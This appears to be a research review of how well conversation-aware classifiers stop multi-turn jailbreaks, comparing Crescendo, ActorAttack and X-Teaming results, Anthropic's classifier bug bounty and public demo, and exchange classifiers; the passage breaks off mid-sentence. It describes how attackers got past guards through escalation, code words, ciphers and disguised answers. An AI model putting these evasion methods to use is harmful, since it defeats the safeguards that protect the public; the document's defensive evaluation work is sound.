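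A conversation test can turn into a single-prompt test if the last message states the harmful request openly. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* incidentally shows how much this matters. Of its 200 attempted Crescendo attacks, 51 crashed because the attacker's prompt became too long, so the study stored only the original harmful request for them, with no conversation. It reports AUROC with and without these 51 attempts, against the same WildChat conversations both times.

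| Detector and input | 149 successful Crescendo attacks | The same attacks plus 51 plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe, single messages | 0.502 | 0.586 |
| GradSafe, all user messages | 0.316 | 0.472 |
| Llama Guard 3, single messages | 0.139 | 0.231 |
| Llama Guard 3, all user messages | 0.194 | 0.344 |

All four results improved, although the detectors were no better at recognising escalation. When GradSafe scores single messages, its AUROC on the 51 requests alone works out to about 0.83. Reporting only the combined figure of 0.586 would have made GradSafe look weakly able to detect Crescendo when it had no such ability. The study therefore bases its conclusions on the 149 genuine conversations.

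*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* removes the assistant's last reply before scoring, but this doesn't solve the problem because the user's last message remains, and in some datasets it contains the whole request. A stricter test would remove both messages and report how many attacks the detector still catches. Removing both would have lowered the SVM's recall on the templated conversations from 96% to about 25%.

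## Do conversation-aware classifiers stop automated attacker agents?

General-purpose guards have mostly failed to stop attacker agents in published tests, even when the guards check the target's reply as well as the prompt. In the 2025 comparison by Wang and colleagues, X-Teaming, the only multi-turn attack that could react to the guards, reached at least 90% of its goals against every general-purpose guard. Few tests cover newer classifiers built for whole dialogues, and the results seldom include how many harmless conversations the classifier flags.

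### How the guardrail comparison worked

Wang and colleagues tested nine guards, some in two versions, on two open models, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. Both models are now old, as is the version of Llama Guard they tested, which Meta built on Llama 2. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. When a guard blocked an exchange, a refusal replaced the reply.

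Two of the attacks take several turns. ActorAttack starts an innocent-looking conversation about people or things associated with a harmful goal, then steers it towards that goal. X-Teaming uses several cooperating agents to plan a conversation, write its messages and revise the ones that fail.

For ActorAttack, Wang and colleagues tested every guard on the same 600 prepared attacks, so the attacker never reacted to a block. They ran X-Teaming live on 100 goals, using Qwen 2.5 32B to write the attacker's messages. If a guard blocked a message, the attacker received a refusal and could try something else.

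Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner each appear in two versions, one that reads only the prompt and one that also reads the reply. Wang and colleagues call the second version "session-level" and say it relies on the dialogue history, but the only difference they specify is the added reply, so the guards may not have received earlier turns. Zhang and colleagues describe Llama Guard and WildGuard as classifying queries and responses without using the conversation. The results are therefore good evidence about the effect of reading the reply, but much weaker evidence about the effect of reading earlier turns.

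### What reading the reply gained

The table gives attack success rates. It includes GradientCuff, which examines the target model's gradients on the prompt, because GradientCuff was the main exception under X-Teaming.

| Guard and input | ActorAttack, Llama 3 | ActorAttack, Vicuna | X-Teaming, Llama 3 | X-Teaming, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.7% | 23.8% | 91% | 96% |
| Llama Guard, prompt | 22.0% | 22.2% | 91% | 97% |
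| Llama Guard, prompt and reply | 22.3% | 23.0% | 96% | 97% |
| WildGuard, prompt | 15.0% | 14.7% | 96% | 92% |
| WildGuard, prompt and reply | 14.8% | 16.5% | 95% | 93% |
| GuardReasoner, prompt | 14.3% | 14.3% | 92% | 94% |
| GuardReasoner, prompt and reply | 10.7% | 10.0% | 95% | 90% |
| GradientCuff | 11.8% | 18.3% | 64% | 93% |

Against ActorAttack, only GuardReasoner clearly worked better when it read the reply as well as the prompt. The attack's success rates on the two targets were 3.6 and 4.3 percentage points lower than when GuardReasoner read the prompt alone, or about 22 and 26 fewer successes out of 600 attacks. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which may help it recognise a harmful answer in innocent wording. For the other two guards, the change in the attack's success rate ranged from 0.2 points lower to 1.8 points higher. Averaged over the three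 guards and both targets, reading the reply lowered ActorAttack's success rate by 0.9 points.

Under X-Teaming, the change ranged from 4 points better to 5 points worse, with an average of 0.7 points worse. These differences are probably noise. One of the other guards, a perplexity filter, flags only garbled text and let every X-Teaming prompt through, yet the success rate on Llama 3 was 96% with the filter and 91% without it. With 100 goals and an attacker that writes new messages each time, the test can't detect a gain of a few points.

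The 64% attack success rate against GradientCuff on Llama 3 is too far below 91% to be noise. But GradientCuff doesn't read the dialogue as text, and on Vicuna the attack succeeded 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to GradientCuff's reliance on the target's own safety training, which is weaker in Vicuna. GradientCuff also flagged 8.3% of ordinary instructions, more than any other guard.

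One entry raises doubt about the ActorAttack results. SmoothLLM, a defence that scrambles some of the characters in a prompt, raised ActorAttack's success rate on Llama 3 from 22.7% to 89.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM suits a different kind of attack, but that wouldn't explain a nearly fourfold increase. The conversations may have run differently with SmoothLLM in place, or GPT-4o may have scored them differently.

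### Fewer false alarms on single prompts

Reading the reply helped more with false alarms. Wang and colleagues ran the guards on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. They publish most of the results on a scale from 0 for the worst guard, which flagged 22.1%, to 1 for the best. If the best guard flagged almost nothing, the scores imply approximately these false-positive rates:

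| Guard | Prompt only | Prompt and reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5% | 1% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% |
| GuardReasoner | 10% | 2% |

When WildGuard read the reply, it stopped about as many ActorAttack conversations on Llama 3 with roughly a sixth of the false alarms. Comparing attack success alone therefore understates the value of reading the reply. A provider could lower the threshold of the reply-reading version until both versions had the same false-alarm rate, and that would probably stop more attacks. The test doesn't show how many more. It also included no harmless conversations, so it doesn't show how often the guards would interrupt someone who asks increasingly specific questions for a good reason.

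### Why X-Teaming's rates are so high

A 95% success rate for X-Teaming is compatible with a guard that blocks most attempts, because X-Teaming needs only one successful attempt per goal. *SEMA* (2026), a paper on training attacker models, notes that X-Teaming's released code samples ten strategies per goal and counts the goal as reached if any of them works. If every strategy would succeed without a guard, and a guard stopped each one independently with a probability of 75%, the attacker would still reach 94% of its goals.

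The judge may also have inflated the rates. X-Teaming scores every reply during the attack and stops when its own judge scores one as a success. *SEMA* points out that such attacks sometimes "hack" the judge as well as the target by finding replies that score well without being very harmful. Wang and colleagues used a similar GPT-based scoring method for their final verdicts, so some of the replies that GPT-4o scored as 5 may be ones that a guard was right to pass. Comparing the guards' decisions with human labels would show how many, but the published rates don't include such a check.

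### Did X-Teaming adapt to the guards?

It seems fair to count X-Teaming as non-adaptive to the guards here, although it could work around individual blocks. Each block reached the attacker as a refusal, which could lead it to rewrite the message. But the attacker had no way to tell a guard's refusal from the model's, and Wang and colleagues describe a single set-up for all the guards, with no prior tuning against any of them.

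*MASCing* (2026) uses a more adaptive test, although its defence changes which parts of the target model process the text rather than classifying it. An attacker agent based on Crescendo is given a description of the defence and told to look for wording that the defence doesn't handle. It gets up to ten rounds per conversation and five independent trials per goal, the same as against the undefended model. Wang and colleagues didn't test their guards against this kind of attacker.

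The distinction hardly matters for X-Teaming, because a better-informed attacker could add only a few points to its 95% success rate. It matters more for ActorAttack's 10% success rate against GuardReasoner. Those attacks were fixed before the test, and an attacker who could retry or study the guard would probably do better.

### Success rates from different papers

These results are hard to compare with newer ones because an attack's success rate depends heavily on how the testers ran it. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect for five attacks on 159 harmful goals. They ran each attack with its original budget of up to 50 exchanges, then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also counted how many successes remained when three judges had to agree. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B.

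| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-Door | 93.1% | 88.7% | 22.6% |
| Chain of Attack | 83.7% | 62.9% | 34.6% |
| X-Teaming | 76.6% | 45.3% | 39.0% |
| Crescendo | 61.0% | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 52.2% | 25.2% | 18.9% |

ActorAttack's developers renamed it ActorBreaker in a revised version of their paper. Crescendo ranks fourth under the original conditions and first under the strictest ones. X-Teaming's success rate on this model ranges from 39.0% to 76.6% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but was 91% in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which used different goals. Subtracting a guarded rate in one paper from an unguarded rate in another could therefore give a 50-point difference that no guard caused.

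The number of attempts makes a similar difference. According to *SEMA*, ActorAttack's published success rate is effectively the best of three attempts, and X-Teaming's is the best of ten. The measured success rate of *SEMA*'s own attack on GPT-4.1-mini was 96.0% with one judge and 79.9% with another.

Even two versions of the same attack can produce different results. *AJAR* (2026), a red-teaming framework, ran its own version of Crescendo and PyRIT's version on the same 200 goals with the same turn limit. *AJAR*'s version succeeded on 91.0% of the goals and PyRIT's on 87.5%. Chance could account for this gap, since *AJAR*'s version succeeded on 22 goals that PyRIT's missed, and PyRIT's succeeded on 15 that *AJAR*'s missed.

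The model playing the attacker can also refuse to write the attack. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a medical safety benchmark, Claude Sonnet refused in 7.9% of conversations at turn two and 53.9% at turn four, while GPT-4o-mini never refused in the same role. The benchmark passed these refusals to the target as if they were user messages. The target gave few unsafe answers to them, so it looked safer in later turns. A tester who overlooked the refusals could credit a classifier with stopping attacks that the attacker had abandoned.

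### Newer guards against the same kinds of attack

*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the ActorAttack test with a newer version of Llama Guard. The paper studies guards that work on encrypted messages, so the server never sees the text, but these guards reached the same verdict as ordinary ones in 99.7% of cases. Llama Guard 3, which read only the prompts, let 98.5% of the 600 attacks through and lowered their success rate on Llama 3 8B from 16.3% to 16.2%. It raised false alarms on 1.83% of harmless single prompts.

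Min and colleagues' unguarded rate is lower than the 22.7% Wang and colleagues reported for the same attacks and target. Min and colleagues used a different judge and cut replies off after 200 tokens, and either could explain the difference. The comparison within each paper is still valid, and in both papers a prompt-only Llama Guard had almost no effect.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* found that Llama Guard 3 also failed on successful Crescendo attacks when given only the user's messages. It tended to rate the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations, whether it processed one message at a time or three.

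Guards that check both prompts and replies can still fail against a stronger attacker. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) trained an attacker agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. When guards checked the prompts and replies of three target models, an attacker trained only on example conversations lost much of its success, while the reinforcement-trained one kept a relatively high success rate. The measured benefit of a guard therefore depends on the attacker, and testing against a weak one can overstate that benefit.

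### Defences built for dialogues

Unlike the guards in these tests, the Neural Barrier Function (NBF) was built to follow a conversation. It represents the state of a dialogue as a point in a vector space and learns a boundary around the safe region, so it can intervene when the conversation is about to leave that region. Zhang and colleagues tested NBF against CrescendoX, their combination of Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's way of revising them and deciding when to retry.

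The attack succeeded on 84.1% of goals against Llama 3 70B with NBF and 88.7% without it. Against GPT-4o, the rates were 81.1% and 84.3%. If the other settings were the same, NBF prevented about seven successful attacks out of 159 goals on Llama 3 70B and five on GPT-4o. These gains are about the size of the gap between the two versions of Crescendo. Zhang and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate with the result, so NBF may have been set to intervene only rarely, and a stricter setting might have stopped more attacks.

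*TRACE* reports a much larger effect, but its main defence is a retrained chat model instead of a separate classifier. Before each reply, the model lists signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, then argues for both a harmless and a harmful reading of the user's intent. It gives the dialogue a risk score from 1 to 5, which serves the same purpose as a conversation-aware classifier, and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or refuse.

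Across seven multi-turn attacks on 120 harmful goals, the average success rate fell from 74.9% for the original Llama 3.1 8B to 14.5% for the retrained model. On harmless but sensitive prompts, the retrained model complied 93.3% of the time. The training data included conversations from five of the seven attacks, although with different goals. The retraining taught the model safer answers as well as the risk score, so the 60-point drop reflects their combined effect.

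*TRACE*'s training data includes 600 harmless conversations that lead step by step to a sensitive but acceptable request. Most test sets lack such conversations, and training on them may help explain why the model did not refuse more often. A test on similar conversations would be more informative than the single prompts behind the 93.3%.

The best of the six alternative defences in *TRACE* had an average attack success rate of 31.4%. The six included two separate guards, NBF and a version of Llama Guard 3 that receives the whole conversation, so neither guard's average can have been lower than that. Either could still have stopped more than half of the attacks that worked on the original model, which would be a far better result for NBF than it achieved against CrescendoX.

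*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) lists several more defences that follow the whole conversation. TurnGate reads the history together with the proposed reply and tries to block the earliest turn that would enable harm. CivicShield has so far been tested only against simulated attacks. Providers would benefit from a comparison of how often the same attacker agent succeeds with and without such a classifier, at a known false-positive rate on realistic conversations. Published comparisons of this kind appear to be very rare.

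There is some reason to expect better classifiers to find a signal. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against three open models and examined the vectors the models computed at the end of the user's message. They looked for the direction in which harmful conversations differed from harmless ones on matching topics. The two kinds were easiest to separate when the model had the full conversation and harder with only the latest message, and they became easier to separate in later turns.

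This differs from Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that a Crescendo conversation makes a harmful reply look harmless. They trained their probe on single exchanges and used it to score the reply, whereas Husieva and Alvarez learned their directions from multi-turn conversations and scored the user's side. A direction learned from one attack generally worked best on that attack. Directions transferred less well to or from X-Teaming than between Crescendo and ActorAttack. A classifier trained on Crescendo conversations could do well on new Crescendo attacks and still miss many X-Teaming attacks.

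## What did the bug bounty and public challenge on Anthropic's first classifiers show?

Anthropic invited people to attack its first classifiers in two tests, and very few got answers to a full set of forbidden questions. Nobody in a two-month bug bounty found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all of the target questions. In a week-long public demo in February 2025, four participants got answers to every question, and Anthropic judged one of their strategies to be universal. In a third test, which used automated attacks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. None of the three tests included message-level screening, so the results don't show how much the classifiers gained from reading earlier turns.

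### What each classifier reads

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with an input classifier and an output classifier. Both learn from a constitution, a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain school chemistry but may not help someone buy restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and replies for each category. The team then translated and reworded these examples, disguised some as known kinds of jailbreak, and trained both classifiers on the results.

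The input classifier is conversation-aware because it reads the whole dialogue, with instructions to check whether any turn so far, from the user or the assistant, contains or requests restricted information. The output classifier reads only the reply.

This division can miss replies that are harmful only in context. If a user has taught the assistant to call a dangerous substance by a harmless name, the output classifier receives only the harmless name. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) later used an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the input that produced it.

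The output classifier works while the chat model is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. The training objective for a reply of T tokens is

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k)), summed over k = 1, …, T

The label y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful. The second term penalises wrong estimates at every position, which trains the classifier to recognise a harmful reply early. The first term, weighted by λ, continues to train the model to predict the next token.

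Stopping a reply partway can still leave the user with harmful text. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 outputs from automated attacks. The system blocked 96.7% of them. In 117 cases, the part the user would already have seen was harmful.

### The bug bounty and the public demo

The table compares the two tests that used human attackers. The figures come from the paper and from Anthropic's accompanying web page, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

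| | Bug bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one question, of 13,960 users |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours and over 300,000 chats, by the 339 |
| Target questions | 10 | 8 |
| Largest prize offered | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Cleared all questions | Nobody | Four |
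| Universal jailbreaks confirmed | None | One, plus one borderline case |

The bounty tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants counted as active if they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours participants spent from usage logs, calibrated against participants' reports. The 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and participants may have overstated their time.

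The participants could adapt to the classifiers because they knew how the system was built and could see when it blocked them. For most of the programme, they could also revise a report once, after learning which answers had passed.

Participants submitted 113 reports, and 85 remained after the organisers removed invalid and superseded ones. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. No report contained answers to more than five questions in detail similar to the unguarded model's, and the best participant got six such answers across all their reports.

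One other report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because the system had kept sending text, up to 128 tokens, after the output classifier flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues exclude this case because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The bounty therefore shows how well a filter can resist human attackers when it is too strict for any provider to use.

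In the demo, the classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, and the four successes came in the last two days. Anthropic considered one strategy borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and change the approach for some other questions. Two other winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, helped organise both tests.

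The demo's classifiers may have been no weaker than the prototype, even though only the demo produced a universal jailbreak. One of the demo's 339 participants found one, a rate of about 0.3%. If each of the bounty's 183 active participants had had the same chance of finding one, the probability that none would succeed is about 58%. The tests also differed in their questions, prizes and scoring.

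Anthropic points to two ways in which the demo was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. Both points are fair, but a determined group could spend much longer than the week participants had.

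### How a rubric decides what counts as an answer

To score answers in the bounty, Sharma and colleagues first had a model without safety training answer each question five times. A language model then listed the important topics in those answers and merged the lists into a rubric. An answer from the guarded system counted as a success if it covered at least half the average number of rubric topics covered by the first model's answers, rounded up.

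Suppose a rubric has 12 topics and an unguarded answer covers eight on average. An answer then needs four topics to pass at half detail, so one with five would pass despite falling well short of the unguarded average. The automated test had a lower minimum, a quarter of that average (α/4), rounded up and never less than two. Two topics would be enough in this example, but a second grader also had to agree that the text answered the question.

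Answers can earn credit under the rubric even if they would not help an attacker. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly used one of two methods. Some participants reworded the question until it concerned a related but harmless process. Others asked for very long answers, which covered more topics. Sharma and colleagues conclude that many successful answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

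They are assessing their own system, but their published examples support this interpretation. The opposite error is also possible. A short answer could contain the one detail an attacker lacked and still fail because it covered too few topics.

The demo used a different grading method, in which Claude compared each answer with one from an unguarded model and decided whether they shared enough detail. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. According to Anthropic, running the grader again would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of two users who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, so grading errors probably did not change the number of winners.

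### Why a search for universal jailbreaks is not a success rate

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, while a search for universal jailbreaks tests whether any one strategy works on the whole set of questions. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If every participant got the model to answer nine of ten questions, the success rate would be very high, but nobody would have a strategy that worked on all ten. In the demo, participants found one universal strategy in more than 300,000 chats. The success rate for complete strategies was therefore tiny, but anyone who learned this one could have reused it until Anthropic changed the classifiers.

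The bounty's main result also depends on how many questions a universal jailbreak has to answer. Sharma and colleagues define one as a strategy that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a domain, but they report that no submission answered all ten. The nine submissions with more than six answers at half detail might meet a looser definition. The claim that no universal jailbreak was found is much better supported at similar detail, where the best submission answered only half the questions.

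The programmer Simon Willison criticised the bounty's focus on universal jailbreaks, because a strategy that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this focus because a non-expert who wants to build a weapon needs reliable help with many steps, so occasional answers may not be enough.

They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker completes a step with probability 95% after a fully detailed answer and 50% after a half-detailed one. Based on the best participant, they assume that the guarded system gives full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise. The chance of completing one step is then

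0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

An attacker would have about a 7% chance (0.77¹⁰) of completing a ten-step process, compared with 60% using an unguarded model. For a 50-step process, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the classifiers reduce that chance by about five orders of magnitude.

In the model, the steps are independent and the attacker cannot ask again after a mistake. Sharma and colleagues present it only as an illustration. Willison's objection is stronger for an attacker who already knows most of the process and may need an answer to only one difficult question. In the bounty, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question.

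### The automated test

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues trained new classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a constitution about chemical weapons. These classifiers guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks combined known jailbreak techniques with ciphers, translation and rewording.

| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 86% | 4.4% |
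| Refusals of ordinary traffic | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Compute cost | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

The classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic's page describes a test on 10,000 prompts, while the paper reports the result for 5,681 attacks held out from training. With either sample size, the reduction in successful attacks is far larger than chance would explain.

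Sharma and colleagues had removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, which helps explain the high success rate without classifiers. They also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms. If that dataset included the test attacks, the 4.4% is slightly too low.

The increase in refusals was 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and was not statistically significant. It was larger for people who asked about chemistry. In 1,000 such conversations, half of them with several turns, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On difficult chemistry questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, the false-positive rate was 26%. The risk of a false alarm is therefore much higher than 0.38% for a chemistry student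 whose questions become more specific.

Reading the input takes most of the extra compute. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of ordinary traffic, the average input had about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600. Both classifiers use the same model, so the input classifier processes about 97% of the tokens they read. An input filter that checked only the latest message would use less compute, but how much less depends on how much of the input is earlier conversation and how much is, for instance, an attached document.

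The test also compared the trained classifiers with versions of Claude that received only instructions or examples. The trained classifiers stopped the most attacks, added the fewest refusals and used the least compute. The comparison is good evidence for the training method, but it doesn't measure the benefit of reading earlier turns, because all the versions read the same text.

### How much the input classifier contributed

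Sharma and colleagues replayed a random 10% of the bounty participants' queries through several versions of the system, using the half-detail threshold. This is the closest thing to a comparison with and without the conversation-aware part.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Claude without classifiers | About 14% |
| Claude with the input classifier | 2% |
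| Claude with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that succeeded against Claude without classifiers, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest. Strictness alone cannot explain this reduction, because a filter that refused 44% of messages at random would have lowered the success rate only from 14% to about 8%.

The 12-point drop measures the effect of adding a classifier that reads the whole dialogue. No version of that classifier read only the latest message, so the drop could come largely from its training on weapons topics rather than from its access to earlier messages. Many of the attacks may have been recognisable from the latest message alone.

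The 14% success rate without classifiers is also far below the 86% in the automated test. The bounty participants had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, so even a model without safety training seldom gave a useful answer.

The same queries succeeded even less often against a later version of the classifiers, which refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. This suggests that the prototype's extreme strictness was unnecessary. But the participants had written their attacks against the prototype and had not adapted them to the later version.

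Both human tests allowed any kind of attack. In a survey, bounty participants mentioned gradual escalation alongside role-play, encoded text, images and splitting a task into parts, but the paper doesn't report success rates by method. Anthropic lists the most successful strategies in the demo as ciphers, role-play, substituted words and prompt injection. Gradual escalation may be missing from Anthropic's list because a classifier that reads the whole dialogue handles it well, or because participants found the other methods quicker, and the published results fit both explanations.

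### Public challenges on other models

The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger public challenge in March and April 2025. It targeted AI agents, which can use tools as well as chat. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded, across 44 forbidden behaviours. The success rate per chat ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B.

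Despite these low rates, participants got every model to show every forbidden behaviour at least once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on the challenge, reports an average success rate of 12.7%, with 5.7% for attacks through direct chat and 27.1% for instructions hidden in data that the agent processed. The average is higher than any single model's per-chat rate, so the two sources must count attempts differently.

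Direct chat attacks could take several turns, but the published results don't separate gradual escalation from other methods. They also compare different models rather than the same model with and without a classifier, so readers can't separate a classifier's effect from that of the model's own training. NIST, the US standards institute, describes another Gray Swan competition, in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model, but these attacks tested hijacking rather than gradual escalation.

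## Does judging prompt and response together reduce successful jailbreaks?

Judging prompt and response together probably reduces successful jailbreaks, but the most direct evidence comes from only 15 successful attacks. In Anthropic's paid red-teaming, participants found about half as many serious jailbreaks per query when one classifier judged the input and reply together as when separate classifiers judged each. That difference could easily be due to chance, and classifier size may also have contributed, since the new classifier was larger than the output classifier it replaced. Another benchmark, of 19 guards, suggests that seeing the reply helps mainly by reducing false alarms.

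### How an exchange classifier works

In Anthropic's first system, the output classifier read the reply without the request. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past this system. Some attackers hid a request in harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together. Others got the model to disguise its answer with code words, metaphors or riddles.

In the conversation about the detective novel, the last reply could come from any crime story if read alone, but it reveals the murderer when read after the questions about alibis.

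An exchange classifier first scores the prompt, as an input classifier would. While the chat model writes its reply, the classifier scores the text in batches of tokens, together with the prompt. It reuses its earlier computations for the prompt and processes only the new tokens, which limits the compute needed for repeated scoring. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

Cunningham and colleagues gave both the prompt and the reply to an ordinary input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, instead of training a special model for this task. They expected the classifier to catch hidden requests more easily once the reply began, because the reassembled text often resembles the ciphers that input classifiers already learn to block.

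Disguising a request also makes the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other; guessing would give 25%. The gap between the two attacks worried them more than the average loss, because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

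### Two serious jailbreaks where the old rate predicts four

The red-teamers had to find strategies that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As in the 2025 bug bounty, language models graded the answers against a rubric. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the eight questions, the answer it produces scores at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

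| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions at half detail | 4 | 1 |
| Reported time to find those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

The paper reports 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt, but its own rates give a factor of 2.1. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as a cut of "more than half". At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so the improvement amounts to about two fewer vulnerabilities.

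To see how easily chance could produce this result, suppose the two systems are equally robust and every query has the same small, independent chance of revealing a vulnerability. Each of the 15 vulnerabilities then falls on the exchange classifier with probability p = 226/(695 + 226), or 0.245, because that system received 24.5% of the queries. The probability that it gets two or fewer is

P(X ≤ 2) = (1 − p)¹⁵ + 15p(1 − p)¹⁴ + 105p²(1 − p)¹³ ≈ 0.25

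Two equally robust systems would therefore produce a split at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier's true vulnerability rate runs from about a twentieth of the old rate to about twice the old rate. A longer test, with 695,000 queries for each system and the same rates, would have found about six vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier, and equally robust systems would still produce a split that favourable about 8% of the time.

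Real queries are not independent, which weakens the evidence further, because several vulnerabilities may come from the same person or the same idea.

The result is even weaker for attacks that answered all eight questions. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced 1.3 such attacks, and the participants found one. It took much longer to develop than the earlier four did on average, but this comparison uses only one new attack and self-reported times.

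The query counts also depend on a filter. Cunningham and colleagues counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the free access for something else. This is sensible, but the number of participants who pass the filter depends partly on how strict the classifier is. The paper doesn't report the rates without the filter.

### A larger classifier and a different chat model

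The new system judged each reply in context, but it also used a larger model to do so. Its exchange classifier was a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the old system read replies with a smaller internal model. The complete new system cost about 50% more to run than the old one. A larger model might have caught more harmful replies even without seeing the input. Running the Haiku-sized classifier on the replies alone would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

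The two systems also protected different chat models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues do not believe this affects the comparison much, because the 2025 research found that a guarded system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

That reply is reasonable. In Sharma and colleagues' replay of the 2025 bounty queries, Claude's own safety training made little difference. But the replay used an older Claude model, and with only two vulnerabilities on one side, even a small effect would matter. The bias could go in either direction, because Opus 4 may refuse more attacks by itself, or it may handle disguised requests better and give the attacker more detailed answers.

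The thresholds are comparable because Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In Anthropic's own traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries and the separate classifiers refused 0.073%. The traffic probably differed between the two chat models, but these figures make it unlikely that the exchange classifier had fewer vulnerabilities simply because it was stricter.

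### Cutting the cost with two stages and a probe

To save compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier, about a third of the size, screens all traffic and passes about 10% of exchanges to the larger one, which makes the decision. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage uses as much compute as about 33 runs of the larger classifier, and the second stage adds ten runs, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total.

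This arrangement lets the first stage raise many false alarms, since an alarm only leads to a second check. Its misses matter more, because an attack it lets through never reaches the better classifier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier red-teaming.

The production system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe on the chat model's activations. At each token, the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results to give a score, z. This adds very little computation because the chat model computes the activations anyway. For one openly available 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

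A single odd token can produce a high score, so in training they average the scores over 16 tokens. The average is written z̄. They then weight the error at each position t by

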